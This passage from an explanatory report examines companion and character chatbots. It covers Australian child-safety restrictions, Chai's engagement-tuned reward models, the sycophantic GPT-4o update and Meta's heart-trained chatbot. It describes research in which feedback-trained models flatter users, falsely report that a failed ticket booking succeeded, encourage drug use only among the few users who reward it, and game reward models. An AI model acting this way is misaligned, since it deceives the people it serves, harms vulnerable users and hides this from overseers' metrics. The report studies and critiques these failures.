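Two companies tried to protect children by restricting their character listings. Character.AI offered under-18s a narrower set of characters and stricter filters. Chai removed characters from its public Discovery Feed and default search when a classifier flagged them as inappropriate for children. These measures resemble the filters that feeds apply to posts, but they act before the chat begins, so they can't catch a character that turns harmful later. They also depended on knowing who was a child. eSafety does not assess how well the companies' detection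 tools worked.

User reports are a poor substitute for such an assessment. In three months, Character.AI confirmed 642 reports about self-harm material, roughly one for every 31,000 monthly users. Anyone who sees a harmful post on a public feed can report it, but only one person sees a reply in a private chat, and that person may have asked for it or be too distressed to object.

Under Australian codes that mostly took effect on 9 March 2026, online services must keep children away from pornography and from material on self-harm, suicide and disordered eating. Companies responded differently. Chub AI had already blocked adult characters in Australia while showing users a message that suggested a VPN, which hides a user's location, and then withdrew from the country in October 2025. Chai ended free access there by 8 March. Character.AI, which faced a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old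 user, announced a ban on minors in late October 2025. In Australia, it ended chat for under-18s and introduced age checks in early 2026.

Comparing use before and after these restrictions could show how much engagement a platform loses by becoming safer, but none of the studies did this. The best evidence is a set of Reddit posts about earlier changes, collected by Kieserman and colleagues. In these posts, people complained that tighter filters interrupted stories and made characters dull, and some exchanged tips for getting around the filters. One user reported getting bored after a few messages and switching between social media apps. Kieserman and colleagues suggest that strict limits may drive people to less regulated platforms, which is plausible but untested.

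If users do move, a restriction can achieve much less than it seems to. Suppose a platform's new rules cut its use by 100 hours, but 40 of those hours move to a site where unsafe replies are twice as common. Users' exposure to unsafe replies from the original 100 hours then falls by only 20 per cent. If 50 hours move, it doesn't fall at all. The twofold difference is realistic, since the least safe platform in the 16-platform study had about twice the score of the safest.

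Chub AI withdrew only from Australia, so researchers could measure the effect on rival platforms by comparing their traffic from Australia and New Zealand before and after the withdrawal. They would have to account for Australians who follow Chub AI's advice to use a VPN, because those users would appear to be in another country.

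## Chai and GPT-4o: chatbots tuned on user approval

Popular characters on AI character platforms tend to be somewhat less safe than others, but choosing a character doesn't change the language model that writes its replies. Some companies also tune the model using signs of approval, such as a thumbs-up or another message from the user. User behaviour then affects what a chatbot tells people as well as which chatbot they find.

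### From choosing posts to shaping replies

A chatbot writes a new reply to every message, whereas a feed can only promote existing posts. A company can use user approval to influence a chatbot's replies in two ways. It can have the chatbot write several candidates and send the one that scores highest on a reward model, a second model that predicts how much users will like a reply. Or it can retrain the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more common.

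Retraining can have a much larger effect because it compounds. Suppose 10 per cent of a chatbot's replies flatter the user, and the reward model always scores flattery highest. If the system sends the best of four candidates, users get flattery 34 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). If the company then trains the chatbot to write like the chosen replies and selects from four again, the share rises to 81 per cent. Another round takes it above 99 per cent. Real reward models favour flattery less consistently, and companies usually limit how much each round of training can change the model. In a feed, the same loop depends on publishers noticing what does well and writing more of it.

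### Chai: choosing the reply that keeps people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company made them more engaging. The team started with GPT-J, a small open model, and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. It then took three steps:

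1. It labelled millions of past replies automatically. One rule counted a reply as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages. Another counted it as engaging unless the user pressed the button that asks for a different reply.
2. It trained a reward model to predict the label from the reply and the conversation so far.
3. For each new message, the chatbot wrote four candidates, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted chance of a good label.

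Chai tested this on live users. In one experiment it gave separate groups of new users different reward models, or none, for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative. If 10 in 100 new users would normally still be active on day 30, the best reward model would raise this to 13. The margins of error are about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between the last two retention figures could be due to chance.

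The reward model trained to lengthen conversations did so, but it increased retention the least. Training to avoid replies that people reject hardly lengthened conversations, yet it increased retention by twice as much. Results were similar for star ratings. Reward models trained to avoid replies with one or two stars lengthened conversations by 9 to 10 per cent, while one trained to favour replies with four stars, the highest rating, had no clear effect.

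The paper's abstract reports increases in conversation length of up to 70 per cent, but the largest in its main results tables is 51 per cent. The text also has the placeholder "X%" where some results should be, so the details should be treated with some caution.

Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, retention, requests for another reply and star ratings, but not whether the chosen replies were safe. The first labelling rule counts any further message as a success, even if the user is distressed or arguing with the chatbot. Chai published its safety principles separately in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023), which lists content safeguarding, stability and robustness, and transparency. A later Chai paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), again compares chatbots by retention and time spent.

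Chai could have measured the effect on safety quite easily, because its system already generated four candidate replies to every message. If a safety classifier had flagged 5 per cent of all candidates as unsafe, but 8 per cent of the chosen ones, selection would have increased the share of unsafe replies by a factor of 1.6. The full set of candidates is a better baseline than a chronological feed, because without the reward model the user would have received a random candidate.

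### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

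Changes can pass separate tests and still fail in combination. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering reply 0.12 higher. Adding one new signal leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.08, but adding both puts it behind by 0.04.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

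OpenAI finished releasing the new version of GPT-4o on 25 April. The company said this version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version. In its first public explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

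A later *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that, in internal tests, OpenAI had compared several candidate versions on real users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, but OpenAI released it anyway.

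OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If they are right, OpenAI had a specific warning and gave it less weight than the usage figures.

The withdrawal didn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to consider that version too sycophantic as well, since he had described "the last couple of" updates that way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases don't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, because some of these people might have become ill anyway.

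Tests on users could miss a danger that affects only a small share of them. In a later sample of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to noticeably change the average rating.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These rules address the decision that went wrong in April, but managers must still be willing to overrule good usage figures.

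GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Some users complained that it was colder. In October OpenAI said it had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and customers can now choose a friendlier personality. Also in October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users 5 per cent by the end of the year.

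Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring GPT-4o, and that users protested. Only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still used it every day. Fortune put this at about 100,000 people, which may be too low, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users. The protests show that a small group was strongly attached to the model, but not whether using it was good for them.

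### Hearts, goodbyes and refusals

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs signal contributed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner experiment that Meta ran on its own chatbot. Users can react to a reply with a heart, and about 1 reply in 1,000 gets one. Meta trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight placed on this prediction (0, 0.1 or 0.3), with the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each chatbot answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

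| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The 28 per cent increase was from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. The goodbyes arose because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight began saying goodbye to users who hadn't finished, sometimes in every reply.

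The versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A version trained on Chai's first labelling rule would probably ask more, because that rule counts a goodbye that ends the conversation as a failure. Juneja and Lomidze suggest that the curiosity in many of Replika's replies keeps users talking, though they did not study how Replika was trained. Both habits can raise the measure a company has chosen without making a reply more useful.

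Training on user approval also discourages refusals. Users seldom reward a chatbot for turning down a request, even when it should, so the heart predictor sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to filter these cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. It only partly did, since safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes helpfulness and safety as maintained.

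*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), by another Meta team, describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team had learned to be wary of thumbs-up ratings, which users tended to give at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. It therefore based its main reward model on trained annotators' judgements, and used predictions of users' behaviour only to help choose training examples.

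Seven of the eight versions tested after launch increased use in week-long experiments, by up to 19.4 per cent among people who used the characters at all. The exception, version 12, reduced use among active users by 2.9 per cent. The reward model had scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons based on users' conversations, an unusually high win rate. Training had raised the reward model's scores without making the replies more appealing to users. The team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

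Needless refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20 per cent to under 5 per cent. That is an improvement if the model got better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, but the rate would also fall if the model refused less of everything. The dozen measures that Nie and colleagues track across all versions don't include a rate of unsafe replies, so they can't show which happened.

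### Simulated users and audiences

Researchers can't ethically train a chatbot to exploit vulnerable people, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B, a small model that had already had safety training, on conversations with good and bad ratings. In one setting, the user asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Admitting the error drew bad ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about temptations such as drugs and gave good ratings to encouragement.

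The team then changed the second setting so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage drug use among those users and give the other 98 per cent suitable advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost far more approval than it gained, but the model could distinguish users by what they revealed about themselves, so it could encourage the 2 per cent without losing approval from the rest.

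As with teenagers' feeds, an average over all users would hide most of this harm, and a standard test that didn't include such users would miss it entirely. The trained models scored about the same as before on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Two remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped more, but the chatbot in the booking setting went from lying to users to talking them out of the trip.

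The main weakness of the study is that the researchers invented the users. They decided that some would reward harm, and these users' backgrounds often hinted that they were gullible, though the result held without such hints. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist and are recognisable, but not how many real users are like this or whether a company's full set of reward signals would prevent the behaviour.

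*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied language models competing for an audience. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote pairs of social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated readers chose between the posts in each pair, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. In their summary, El and Zou report that a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. Those figures are for Qwen, whose posts won 57.5 per cent of contests against its untrained version, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's posts, after the same training, won 52.4 per cent, and the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

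Most of the other results suggest harm. For example, after training, both models made slightly more misleading sales pitches and encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often. But two models and simulated readers aren't enough to establish how often popularity and honesty conflict. In the one test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons, so at least some of what pleased the simulated audience also pleased humans.

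### Feeling better during the chat

Even an honest rating can mislead if the user gives it too early. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed 102 adults who already used AI companions. The participants talked to characters modelled on popular ones from Character.AI for seven days, then did not use the platform for the next seven. They reported their mood at the start of each day's chat and after five and ten minutes, and filled in a depression questionnaire on days 0, 7 and 14.

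Mood tended to rise during each day's chat in all four groups of participants, though not significantly among the 12 people whose main problem was anxiety. Over the week, however, the anxious group's mood declined. Depression scores fell during the week of use in two groups, one with mild distress and one with high depression, loneliness and anxiety, but rose again in the mild-distress group after use stopped. A thumbs-up at the end of a chat would have reflected only the rise in mood during that chat.

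Deng and colleagues conclude that short-term relief can mask longer-term deterioration, but their evidence for deterioration is weak. The mild-distress group had ten members, and the test statistic printed for its rise (Z = 1.05) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, not the reported 0.040. The study also had no comparison group without a companion. And if the companion had been helping people, their symptoms would be expected to return when they stopped using it. The study is better evidence that mood within a chat and mood over a week can move in different directions.

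It also gives a reason not to rely on content filters to find the people at risk. An automated filter and two researchers flagged 24 per cent of the healthy group's exchanges, mostly for violence or harassment, compared with 6 to 11 per cent in the three vulnerable groups. The group flagged most often had the most stable moods, perhaps because many of its members were enjoying a story.

A larger study by OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab notes that this is a correlation, so feeling bad may have led people to use ChatGPT more. A company that measures success by usage would still take their heavy use as a sign of satisfaction.

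### What else users reward

Users want more than flattery. Many people complained about the April update as soon as it came out, and one of them tested it by proposing a "soggy cereal cafe", which ChatGPT said "has potential". Han and colleagues found that users also gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, and that predicted hearts and predicted helpfulness generally rose together. When a user said they were unhappy, the higher-scoring reply offered sources of immediate support. On Meta's character platform, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from about 27 to 16 per cent over the 15 versions, while engagement grew.

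This suggests that approval is a fairly good guide to qualities people can judge immediately, such as whether a character stays in role, but a worse one when they can't check the answer. The heart predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and the simulated customers who rated a booking highly could not have known that it had failed.

Asking for the rating later would help in some of these cases. A traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket won't give the chatbot a thumbs-up. Delay would help less with companion chatbots, because someone who has come to depend on one may still rate it highly after a month.
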